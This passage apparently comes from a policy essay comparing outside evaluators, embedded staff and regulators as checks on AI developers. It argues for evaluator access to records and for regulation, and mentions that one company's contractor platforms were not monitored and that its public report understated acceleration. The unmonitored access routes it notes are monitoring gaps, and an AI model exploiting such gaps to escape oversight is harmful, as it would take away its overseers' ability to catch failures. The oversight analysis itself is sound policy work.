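| Power to compel | Short pauses, if the company allows them | Can stop a product, if the company allows it | None beyond publication | Fines, orders and demands for records |

Only the first two columns are much use for a fault like the wrong pauses. An outside evaluator who visited once a quarter would have found the problem long after the first wrong charges. Basing an evaluator permanently in the building would shorten this delay, but she would still need access to customer records, which Anthropic's arrangement excludes for good privacy reasons.

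Outsiders are more useful where a company's own staff have stopped looking or prefer not to say what they found. Evaluators can test routes to the model that everyone assumes are monitored. Anthropic's contractor platforms, for example, were not monitored. Evaluators can also compare the company's public and internal accounts, as METR did when it concluded that Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration.

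Outside evaluators and embedded staff need to share information with each other. An evaluator depends on embedded staff to explain what the records mean and which worries never became an alert, so letting her talk only to approved employees defeats much of the purpose of having her on site. She can also help the staff. If a product manager keeps overruling an engineer's warnings, the engineer can show the record to an evaluator whose salary the manager doesn't influence and who can describe the pattern in public.

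A regulator is unlikely to be the first to notice a new failure, but it can make it harder for developers to abandon the other arrangements. It could require a developer to give qualified evaluators access, prevent the developer from choosing all of them, and demand the dates needed to calculate how long failures took to detect. Under the voluntary agreements of 2026, a developer can still narrow an evaluator's access or decline to renew it when the findings become inconvenient.
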